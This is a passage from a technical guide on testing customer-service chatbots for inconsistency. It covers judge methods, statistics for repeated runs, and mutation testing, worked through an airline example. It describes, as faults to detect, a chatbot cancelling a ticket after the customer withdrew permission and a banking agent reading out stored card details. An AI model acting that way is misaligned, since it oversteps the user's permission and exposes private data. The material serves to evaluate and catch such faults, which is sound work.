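By default, VISTA uses the conversation to extract claims but not to check them. With GPT-5, this version found 15% of the contradictions, compared with 86% when the model was also given the conversation during checking. Llama scored 67.0, barely above the 66.7 that a judge would score by calling every dialogue contradictory.

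The record helped weaker models most. Removing it from the version with the full conversation lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 72.7 to 50.0, but GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1. With a strong model, a record is probably useful mainly because it lets a tester see which claims led to the verdict.

VISTA's scores on its four main benchmarks are weak evidence of how well it detects inconsistency. On one of them, BEGIN, VISTA with GPT-5 classified 87.2% of replies correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5 asked directly, but the task was to find unsupported statements. People labelled 888 claims from the four benchmarks and found only eight contradictions.

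### SKG-Eval's graph of statements

SKG-Eval stores statements in a more rigid form. A language model turns each one into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Standard fare – includes – one checked bag". It also labels what the statement is about (a quantity or a requirement, for example) and whether it is a fact, advice or a hypothesis. A program then compares new statements with earlier ones about the same subject, using a fixed series of rules. The main ones are:

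- If only one of the two relations is negated and the objects are similar, the program reports a contradiction with 0.95 confidence.
- If the relations are opposites on a fixed list, such as "increases" and "decreases", the confidence is 0.88.
- If the relations are similar but the numbers differ, it is 0.92.
- If only one value can be true and the objects differ, the confidence depends on how different they are.

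The first rule that applies decides the result. The logic score is 1 minus that rule's confidence, and a logic score below 0.60 caps the whole reply's score at 0.40, which is a fail. If the airline's chatbot changes the bag limit from 23 kg to 20 kg, the rule's confidence is 0.92, so the logic score is 0.08 and the reply fails. The report lists both statements and the rule so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

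These rules alone would penalise a chatbot for accepting a legitimate change. In Shil and Samui's example, a user has the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and then writes, "Please change the slogan to 'Morning Spark: Relax and unwind'." SKG-Eval classifies the request as a revision and leaves the old slogan out of that comparison. It keeps the old slogan in the graph in case it comes up again.

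This filter looks for a user's request to change something, but it doesn't check whether the user has the authority to change it. A customer can choose a slogan but not the airline's baggage allowance. If the customer writes "Change that to two bags", the filter could suppress the comparison that would catch fault C. It could also cause a false alarm when the chatbot opens the booking record, finds a Saver fare and corrects itself, because the user didn't request a change. An airline would need to add its own rules about who decides what.

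SKG-Eval can also mistake two subjects for one, because it merges subjects whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.80. For example, it might treat two booking numbers as the same ticket and report their different refunds as a contradiction. Shil and Samui found that errors in extracting statements and matching subjects were the most common practical problems.

On *MultiChallenge*, SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o given the full history. SKG-Eval cost $0.71 per 1,000 turns, and GPT-4o cost $27.10. The researchers report steady results even for *MultiChallenge* conversations of more than 30 turns, which is puzzling because the published benchmark has none longer than ten.

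A second comparison used SKG-Probe, a diagnostic set that Shil and Samui wrote themselves. SKG-Eval had a mean F1 of 79.8, against 60.4 for GPT-4o with the conversation history. But SKG-Probe has only six sessions, each built around one mechanism in SKG-Eval's design. The reported scores cover five kinds of contradiction and drift but not user-authorised changes, so the evidence for the filter that handles those changes is mostly the worked example.

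### When a claim loses its support

Two replies can agree with each other and still be inconsistent with the conversation. Suppose the chatbot promises 240 euros at turn 2, and the customer explains at turn 8 that they gave the wrong booking. If the chatbot promises 240 euros again at turn 9, the two promises match, but the second relies on a booking that the customer has said was wrong.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this problem. It keeps a map of every claim, who made it, which other claims it depends on, and whether it still stands. A language model translates each message into one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining a claim or revising it. A program then updates the map. For the refund, the map would contain this chain:

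the customer is asking about K7M2QX → the ticket is Standard → the refund is 240 euros

To check a reply, the program traces every claim the reply depends on and accepts the reply only if all of them still stand. When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links in the other direction and lists every conclusion that depended on it, directly or indirectly. Here, withdrawing the booking number would remove the support for the 240 euros.

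He and colleagues tested five models on questions about facts that had changed, comparing the map with a search that returned old and new facts together. When a question needed one fact, accuracy rose from 46–95% with the search to 94–98% with the map. When it needed several linked facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%. These results used structured updates from the benchmark. When GPT-4o read the raw text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on the three models and two shorter text lengths tested.

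In long, open-ended conversations, the map helped only when someone had revised a relevant fact. In those cases, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with the search. When nothing relevant had changed, the average was 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with the search. All these tests measured the quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the map can detect an inconsistent chatbot.

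The researchers proved that the program traces the links in the map correctly, but the language model can still build the wrong map. With the best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for 63% of turns in a 13-turn conversation between engineers. It did so only 30% of the time for the four turns that matter most for consistency, which changed a claim's standing or introduced something new.

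### A judge that reads the whole conversation

A language model that judges the whole conversation can work out that there are two bookings or only one brother, but it can still misjudge what it reads. Without the time of each message, it may also report a contradiction when a Saver ticket passed its 24-hour limit between the two answers. It needs the policy, the booking record and the message times as well as the conversation.

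Subtle contradictions are harder for a judge to catch. *RankJudge* gives the judge two conversations about the same document, one of which contains a single flawed turn. The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets no credit unless all three are right. One of the seven types of flaw is self-contradiction, in which the flawed turn shifts a qualifier or reframes an earlier claim. It accounts for 88 of the 652 pairs.

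The 21 judges varied widely in ability. On a scale where 400 extra points multiply a judge's odds of success by ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,959 and gpt-oss-20b scored 762. Weaker judges tended to call every flaw "evasion", so their explanations would be a poor guide for someone fixing a chatbot.

GPT-5.5, which wrote the conversations, ranked second among the judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. A tester should therefore avoid using the same model to plant contradictions and to look for them. The researchers also rewrote Opus 4.7's judging prompt in four ways, but none brought it up to the level of the older Opus 4.6. Switching to another judge may help more than rewriting the prompt.

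The task in *RankJudge* is easier than ordinary testing in one respect, because the judge knows that one of the two conversations has a flaw. The airline's judge will mostly read conversations with no contradiction, so the main risk is a false alarm. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that a failure is real, since people confirmed only 86 of the 150 failures that AgentEval's judge and auditor agreed on.

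### When every sentence is true

With fault B, the chatbot truthfully reports the cancellation and refund. True statements can't contradict one another, so comparing them won't reveal that the chatbot acted without permission. A tester can tell whether it had permission only from the order of events.

Burdisso and colleagues built *DIALFORK* to test methods for finding such deviations. Two language models played a user and an agent in 24 kinds of task and produced 2,134 conversations that followed the correct procedure. The researchers then replayed each conversation and, at one of four known turns, gave the agent an instruction that made it deviate. The agent might follow the wrong procedure, skip or repeat steps, pursue a different goal, or keep interrupting the task with a competing one. In one example, it announces "Your viewing is booked!" before asking which apartment the user wants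 to see. The collection contains 36,278 dialogues, made up of the original conversations and 16 altered versions of each.

Thirty people checked a sample of 428 conversations. They placed the start of the deviation within one agent turn of the true position in 77% of cases, and at the exact turn in 67%. They knew what the added instruction was, which should have made the task easier.

The researchers tested three automatic approaches. The first learns from correct conversations which kinds of message usually follow one another, and reports the first improbable step while the conversation is still going on. In the other two, one of five language models reads the finished conversation. It is given the written procedure in one approach but not in the other. The distances below count the user's and the agent's messages separately.

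| Method | Average distance from the true start | Deviations reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable steps | 1.9–2.2 messages | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Language model without the procedure | 4.5–6.5 messages | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Language model with the procedure | 1.8–2.6 messages | 93–97% | 17–82% |

Without the written procedure, two of the five language models did worse than always guessing the first message, which would be wrong by 5.6 messages on average. Giving a judge the procedure is worthwhile, although it also led most of the models to raise more false alarms.

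For the airline's cancellation process, a log of events and the temporal rule from the section on state graphs are more reliable than any of these. The automatic methods are more useful for procedures that nobody has written down precisely, but their settings need checking on new conversations. The researchers set the method that looks for improbable steps to raise false alarms on about 5% of the conversations it had learned from, and it raised them on 12–16% of new ones.

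### Measuring a judge's errors

A tester can measure a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those of people:

1. Write the requirement and the definition of a contradiction, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Collect conversations with and without contradictions. Two people label each one independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their disagreements.
3. Run the judge on these conversations with the same model and prompt that it will use in the real test.
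4. Calculate the detection rate, which is the share of real contradictions that the judge reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean conversations that it reports.

The tester shouldn't use the judge to find the contradictions in step 2, because the sample would then leave out the ones the judge misses, making its detection rate look too high. Planting contradictions is quicker than searching for real ones, but the judge may find planted ones easier or harder to detect.

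Suppose 50 of the airline's 1,000 conversations contain a contradiction. The judge detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950.

| | Conversations | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a contradiction | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Without one | 950 | about 48 | about 902 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 88 | about 912 |

More than half of the judge's reports of a contradiction are false, although it classifies 94% of the conversations correctly. Conversations without a contradiction are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false reports than true ones. The judge also reports contradictions in 8.8% of conversations, when the true figure is 5%.

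### Correcting the estimate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let r be the true share of contradictions, p the share that the judge reports, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The reports consist of detected contradictions and false alarms:

p = d × r + f × (1 − r)

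Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, p is 0.0875 before rounding, so r = (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. The correction requires d to be larger than f, so the judge must do better than guessing.

In practice, the tester has to estimate d and f from a sample. If the estimates come from 100 contradictory and 100 clean conversations, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval for r of roughly 0% to 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the conversations are clean. A person who read 200 randomly chosen conversations and found ten contradictions would get a narrower interval, about 3% to 9%. For a rare fault, human reading can therefore give a more precise estimate than a corrected judge with the same number of labels.

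The judge is much better at finding examples. A person who reads its 88 reports will find 40 contradictions, while 88 conversations chosen at random would contain only four or five.

A judge's error rates measured on one chatbot's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.75 in the airline example). When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for two models made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that appeared conclusive.

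The same thing could happen when the airline updates its chatbot. Suppose the new version still contradicts itself in 5% of conversations, but its wordier replies raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The judge now flags 11.6% of conversations, and correcting this with the old rates gives (0.116 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 8.8%. The new version appears much less consistent, although only the judge's accuracy has changed. The tester should therefore label a fresh sample from each version. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each version.

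### Choosing a method for each requirement

The simplest rule is to check each requirement with the strictest method that can express it, and to leave only the rest to a language model or a person.

| Requirement | Method | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot acts only with permission (fault B) | Check the database and the order of events after every turn | Whether an unclear message was a withdrawal |
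| A number stays the same (fault C) | Extract the number and compare it with the policy and the customer's account | Replies such as "You may be right" |
| A yes-or-no answer stays the same (fault A) | Ask a judge the same narrow question about each reply, then compare its answers with a program | Hedged replies such as "usually refundable" |
| Recommendations respect the customer's conditions | Compare the recommended flight's details with the conditions | Whether the customer has relaxed a condition |
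| An answer changes when the facts behind it change | Record which facts each answer depends on | Whether the new fact comes from someone with authority over it |
| Qualifiers and emphasis stay the same | Give a calibrated judge the full conversation | Every reported conflict |

Similarity scores can help a tester group replies for reading, but the tester shouldn't use them to decide whether a chatbot has contradicted itself, so the table leaves them out.

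## How many runs are needed and what to count

A chatbot may answer differently when the tester sends the same messages again, so even a correct verdict on one conversation is weak evidence about the next. Before attributing a failure to the conversation history, the tester needs to know how often the chatbot fails when the history stays the same.

### Separating chance from the effect of the history

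Suppose the airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund in 20% of sessions, whatever the customer has said earlier. A tester runs the original conversation once and an altered version once. In 16% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.2), the original will pass and the altered version will fail, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the alteration caused the failure.

The remedy is to run both versions many times in fresh sessions and compare the failure rates. Alternating between them helps, because a server problem will then affect both about equally. Suppose the chatbot fails in 3 of 50 original sessions (6%) and 12 of 50 altered ones (24%). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

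(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Here the interval runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points. The history probably matters, but the size of its effect is still very uncertain.

The tester can check the procedure by comparing two batches of runs of the unchanged conversation. The true difference between them is zero, so a procedure that often reports an effect is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test like this, on two samples from the same model.

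Even on large tests, scores vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Within each set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The model then searched different places in each run and fixed the bug in only one.

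Lowering the temperature can also change the result the tester is trying to measure. One agent's average success rate fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise. The airline should test at the temperature it uses with customers. A language-model judge also adds variation, which the tester can measure by having it judge the same transcripts several times, as in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026).

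### Failures per turn, conversation and requirement

Suppose the tester runs 100 sessions of ten turns. Nine replies across six sessions break a requirement. The chatbot calls the ticket refundable in 80 sessions and later contradicts that answer in four of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per turn | 9 failed replies ÷ 1,000 replies | 0.9% |
| Per conversation | 6 sessions with a failure ÷ 100 sessions | 6% |
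| Per requirement (refund answer) | 4 sessions that break it ÷ 80 in which it applies | 5% |

The rate per turn can look reassuringly low. If the chatbot has a 2% chance of failing at each of 20 turns, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

But turns in the same conversation are often not independent. Suppose something in one conversation out of ten confuses the chatbot and makes it fail at 20% of turns, while it never fails in the other nine. The average failure rate is still 2% per turn, but only about 10% of conversations contain a failure. With 20-turn conversations, the same average could mean anything from 2% of conversations failing at every turn to 40% failing exactly once. The tester should therefore count failed conversations directly.

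The risk may also change during a conversation. With fault A, it is zero until turn 9. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Depending on the model, the risk of taking the small reward stayed roughly flat, was highest near the start, or peaked twice. The task is very different from customer service, but the results show why a tester shouldn't assume a constant risk.

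To study timing, the tester records the turn at which each session first fails and calculates the risk at each turn among the sessions that reached it without failing. Suppose 5 of 100 sessions first fail at turn 3, and 15 end without a failure between turns 3 and 9. Of the remaining 80, 8 fail at turn 9. The risks at turns 3 and 9 are 5% and 10%, so the chance of getting through turn 9 without a failure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the chance of failing by then is 14.5%. Dividing the 13 failures by 100 would give 13%, because it counts the 15 sessions that ended early as passes.

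This calculation assumes that those 15 sessions would have been as likely to fail as the others. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies the same approach to conversations with up to eight objections. It treats a conversation without a failure as one that might have failed after the eighth objection. Position-weighted consistency also depends on when failures occur, but it is a single score and doesn't show the risk at each turn.

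### Passing every time, or at least once

A customer needs the chatbot to work on the first attempt, and the airline needs it to work for every customer with the same request. *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark then averages the estimates over all its tasks.

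Suppose the chatbot succeeds in six of eight runs. Of the 28 ways to choose two of those runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Similarly, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates the true value on average.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

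| Number of runs (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because only two of the eight runs failed, so any four runs must include at least one success. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try several pieces of code and keep one that works. It is less useful for judging an airline chatbot, because a customer whose ticket is wrongly cancelled can't choose the result of a better run.

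The two measures can differ greatly. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted planning and scheduling problems three times each. It solved 11 of the 34 hardest problems at least once, but solved only one in all three attempts.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, so the airline should report pass^k for each important scenario as well as the average.

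### How many runs to plan

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of runs needed.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every run passes. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. With 95% confidence, the limit is

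1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26% after ten runs and 3% after 100. For larger samples, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

Seeing no failures never proves that the failure rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) includes a case equivalent to a fault that occurs in 0.5% of runs. A tester who made 299 runs would see no failures 22% of the time.

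These limits apply only to the kind of conversation that the tester ran. A tester learns nothing about fault A from three hundred clean runs of a four-turn script. Starting from prepared histories raises a similar problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start AI agents from prepared points in a dangerous task. Its guarantees for real use assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed at the next step in real use than from the prepared point, and the tests don't check this. The airline would similarly have to assume that its chatbot is no more likely to fail after a history it wrote itself than after one the tester prepared.

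### Why ten branches aren't ten conversations

Branches from one saved conversation share a history, so their results tend to resemble each other. Such a group is called a cluster, and treating its members as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

Suppose the tester saves 20 conversations and runs ten branches from each. The chatbot fails in all ten branches from two conversations and in none of the others, so it fails in 20 of 200 branches, or 10%. Treating the branches as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. But the branches from each conversation all agree, so the 200 branches measure the failure rate no more precisely than one branch from each conversation would.

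Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. In a slightly simplified form, it is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of the deviations in each cluster)²]

A deviation is a branch's result (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) minus the overall failure rate, and n is the total number of branches. The deviations sum to 9 in each of the two failing conversations and −1 in each of the other 18. The standard error is therefore √180 ÷ 200, or 6.7 percentage points, more than three times the first figure. Miller found a similar ratio in real data from a reading test with many questions about each passage.

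With so few failing conversations, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval that extends below zero. The tester can resample instead:

1. Draw 20 conversations at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all ten branches of each.
2. Calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the rates.

This gives an interval of about 0% to 25%, which is still rough because only two conversations fail. The lower end is clearly too low, since the tester has already seen failures. The tester needs more saved conversations, and adding branches to the same 20 would barely help.

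When the aim is an average over many scripts, repeating a script adds less precision than running a new one. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Under that assumption, running 20 scripts ten times each gives an average with twice the standard error of running 200 scripts once each, though both take 200 sessions. Repeated runs are still useful for finding which scripts give unstable results.

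### Comparing two versions

To check for a regression, a change that makes the chatbot worse, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. This paired comparison removes much of the noise from some scenarios being harder than others.

Suppose the tester runs each version once on 200 scenarios.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
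|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 160 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 22 |

The failure rate rises from 12.5% to 18.5%. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the change of about −1 to 13 percentage points, which includes zero. Using the pairs narrows it to about 2 to 10 points, so the new version is probably worse. If each saved conversation has several branches, the tester should keep them together when calculating the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons. If a judge supplied the verdicts, each version also needs its own correction for the judge's errors.

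Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement in a typical agent would require nine runs of all 500 tasks per version, and a one-point improvement would require 36.

Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If two versions are equally good, a single comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tester checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%. The tester should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks, such as a sequential test or a set of limits that remain valid at every check, like those in *CITE* (2026).

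Testing many requirements at once also produces false alarms. With 40 independent requirements and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is an 87% chance of at least one. For some requirements, though, one confirmed failure, such as a cancellation after a withdrawal, should be enough to stop a release without any statistics.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines several of these methods in a tool for testing AI agents. The tester sets a minimum pass rate, and the tool calculates a Wilson interval, a type of confidence interval that works well with small samples. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if all of it is below. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. With a minimum of 85% and an observed pass rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

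For regressions, AgentAssay's formula requires 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of a statistically significant result when the pass rate falls from 90% to 80%. The tool reports a regression only if the result is significant and the observed drop meets a minimum set by the tester. If the minimum is ten points and the true drop is exactly ten, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time, however many runs the tester makes. A tester who wants to catch ten-point drops reliably therefore needs to set a lower minimum.

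AgentAssay can also save runs with a sequential test, which updates a score after each run. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with a 5% risk of wrongly failing the agent and a 10% risk of wrongly passing it. A passing run changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, and a failed run changes it by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69. The agent passes the test if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. With no failed runs, the agent passes the test after 20 runs. Each failed run cancels about six passing ones.

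A 90% pass rate is far too low for a chatbot that can cancel tickets. Distinguishing 99% from 98% with the same error risks would take at least 222 runs, even if all of them passed.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test reduced the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. But every run passed, so the experiments measured how quickly the test accepts an agent that always passes, not how well it detects a drop in the pass rate. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with planted regressions.

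The tool can also compare "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used and how long its replies were. The reported 86% detection rate is for changes in these fingerprints, which can happen without any contradiction, for example when a chatbot starts giving shorter replies.

The reported saving of 100% comes from analysing stored conversations instead of running new ones. This works for checking coverage or looking for broken rules in past conversations. It can't show whether a new version is worse, because that version has no stored conversations yet, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. The statistical guarantees hold only if runs are independent and the model doesn't change during the test.

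AgentAssay's state-coverage score needs similar care:

coverage = 1 − e^(−s/λ)

Here s is the number of different states that the tests reached, and λ is the number that the tester expects for this kind of agent. Suppose the airline's tests visit all four states of the cancellation graph. Although no states are left to visit, the score is 86% if λ is 2, 63% if λ is 4 and 39% if λ is 8. The score also depends on how the tester groups conversations into states. As with transition coverage, tests with a high score can still miss fault A.

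### Reading the airline's results

Suppose the airline's developers have tried to fix the three seeded faults, and any that remain now appear only in some sessions. The tester runs one script for each history in 100 fresh sessions. These results are invented and exclude void sessions.

| Requirement | Failures with the test history | Failures with the comparison history | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
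| A: The refund answer stays the same | 18 of 100 (asks again at turn 9) | 2 of 100 (asks again at turn 4) | Difference of 8 to 24 points |
| B: The chatbot cancels only with permission | 0 of 100 (customer withdraws) | 0 of 100 (customer confirms, and the chatbot should cancel) | At most 3% after a withdrawal |
| C: The bag allowance stays the same | 12 of 100 (customer objects) | 10 of 100 (neutral follow-ups) | Difference of −7 to 11 points |

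For fault A, the longer conversation clearly makes a contradiction more likely. For fault B, the tester found no failures, but the chatbot could still cancel after up to about 3% of withdrawals like the one in the script. For fault C, the chatbot changes the bag allowance in about one session in ten even when nobody objects. The developers should first look for a cause other than pressure, though the results don't rule out a moderate effect of pressure.

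The tester chose these scripts to provoke faults, and nobody knows how often customers have similar conversations, so the total of 30 failures in 300 sessions across the test histories doesn't show that 10% of customers will receive inconsistent service. The table also doesn't show that fault B is fixed, or that customers' objections caused all 12 failures in the last row. For fault A, the chance that three customers all get the right refund answer is only 55%. The chance that at least one of them does is 99%, but reporting that as the success rate would be misleading.

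## Which faults each approach finds and misses

Unlike the airline's developers, who had planted the three faults themselves, a company testing a real chatbot doesn't know what is wrong with it, so it has to choose tests by the kinds of fault they can reveal.

### Eight kinds of fault

The table compares the four approaches, assuming a competent tester uses each in its ordinary form. Entries marked E are based on an experiment, and those marked R are based on reasoning about how the method works.

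| Fault | Scripted scenario | Altered history | State graph | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten fact | Likely: a later request depends on the fact (E) | Possible: the fact moves nearer to the question or further away (R) | Unlikely: the graph seldom records individual facts (R) | Likely: the same request can follow several saved points (R) |
| Contradiction after a topic change | Possible: the tester has to guess the length of the gap (E) | Likely: the replies after two histories disagree (E) | Unlikely: both answers belong to the same state (R) | Likely: a neutral branch shows whether the topic matters (R) |
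| Reversal under pressure | Likely: the customer objects several times (E) | Unlikely: reordering polite messages adds no objection (R) | Possible: the graph needs an arrow for objections (R) | Likely: an objection and a neutral message follow the same history (R) |
| Skipped check | Possible: the story has to reach the check (E) | Unlikely: reordering can remove the need for the check (R) | Likely: each check gets its own tests (E) | Likely: the branch can start just before the check (E) |
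| Wrong value repeated consistently | Likely: the expected value comes from the policy (R) | Unlikely: the replies agree (E) | Unlikely: a graph inferred from the chatbot contains the same mistake (R) | Unlikely: every branch repeats the value (R) |
| Hidden database error | Only with a database check: the reply can sound right (E) | Only with a database check: the replies can agree (R) | Only with a database check: an inferred state comes from the reply (R) | Only with a database check and a fully restored database (R) |
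| Rare path | Unlikely: someone has to think of it (E) | Possible: random orders include unusual ones (E) | Likely if the path is on the graph (E) | Possible: an unusual message leads away from the usual route (E) |
| Unmet user need | Likely: the simulated customer has a goal (E) | Unlikely: the test compares answers, not their usefulness (R) | Unlikely: the graph records steps, not needs (R) | Possible: a simulated customer can continue towards the goal (R) |

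Eighteen of the 32 entries rest on reasoning alone. An E means only that someone has observed the effect, usually on a chatbot very different from the airline's. For example, the evidence for altered histories comes mainly from short factual questions about a text. The evidence for branching comes mainly from one method, DIVERT.

Comparing a chatbot's replies with each other can't reveal a wrong value that the chatbot repeats consistently. This is the clearest case where one approach can't replace another. A tester can add a check against the policy to any approach, but a scripted test usually includes one from the start because its author has to decide what counts as a pass.

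The AgentEval failures that Lin and colleagues published suggest a similar division. Three of the five examples from replays of ordinary tasks involved wrong prices or fees, such as a $100 charge for bags that should have been free, compared with one of the seven from state-graph tests. Most of the other state-graph examples involved missing checks or disclosures, as when a banking agent read out a customer's stored card details. The researchers chose which examples to publish, so these counts are only suggestive.

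### The three seeded faults under all four approaches

The results for the airline's faults depend on details that a tester wouldn't know in advance.

| Fault | Scripted scenario | Altered history | State graph | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refundable, then non-refundable | Finds it with the second refund question at turn 9, misses it at turn 4 | Finds it if the first refund question moves to turns 3–7, misses it at turn 8 | Misses it: eight messages can cover every arrow | Finds it with the refund question at turn 9, misses it at turn 8 |
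| B: cancels after a withdrawal | Finds it if the chatbot has already asked for a "yes" | Misses it: the replies can agree in every order | Finds it with the "withdraws" arrow and a database check | Finds it from a point saved just after the request for a "yes" |
| C: gives up the baggage rule | Finds it if the customer objects at least twice | Misses it unless the original script contains objections | Misses it: the cancellation graph has no baggage questions | Finds it if the branch contains at least two objections |

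Scripts and branching can find all three faults, but the tests in this table were designed with the faults already known. Someone who didn't know about the six-turn limit might well have put only three questions between the two about refunds and missed fault A. Random reordering finds only fault A, but it would probably have done so without that knowledge.

As the entry for fault C shows, changing a single message can miss a fault, because a chatbot with fault C would pass on a branch where the customer objects once and is then polite.

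Full sessions can reveal everything about these faults that branching does, but they need more messages. The three branches for fault A take 13 customer messages (seven shared and two in each branch), while three full sessions take 27. The four endings for fault B take 9 instead of 15, and the three baggage sessions for fault C take 14 instead of 18. Branching saves the most messages when the shared opening is long.

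### Comparing tests by planting faults

A tester can measure how well a set of tests detects faults by planting some on purpose. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each faulty copy of the program is a mutant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the chatbot and plant one fault in each.
2. Discard the copies that no longer run, and those whose behaviour the change doesn't affect.
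3. Run the same tests on the original and on every remaining copy.
4. Count a fault as detected if a test passes on the original and fails on the copy.

The detection score is then

score = detected faults ÷ (planted faults − broken copies − unchanged copies)

As in any comparison of two versions, the tester has to repeat each test on both.

Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, used this procedure to evaluate tests from Botium, the tool that generates conversations from a chatbot's design. They used their own tool, MutaBot, to plant faults in three chatbots built on Rasa, an open-source platform. Some faults affected the chatbot's structure, for example by deleting an intent (something the user may want). Others affected the conversation flow, for example by removing a step or changing how long a session lasts.

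MutaBot produced 183 faulty copies. The researchers excluded 25 that were broken and 26 that behaved like the original, which left 132.

| Chatbot | All faults detected | Structure faults detected | Flow faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 of 12 | 6 of 13 |
| Food ordering | 27 of 35 (77%) | 20 of 23 | 7 of 12 |
| Customer service | 31 of 72 (43%) | 23 of 37 | 8 of 35 |
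| Total | 70 of 132 (53%) | 49 of 72 (68%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

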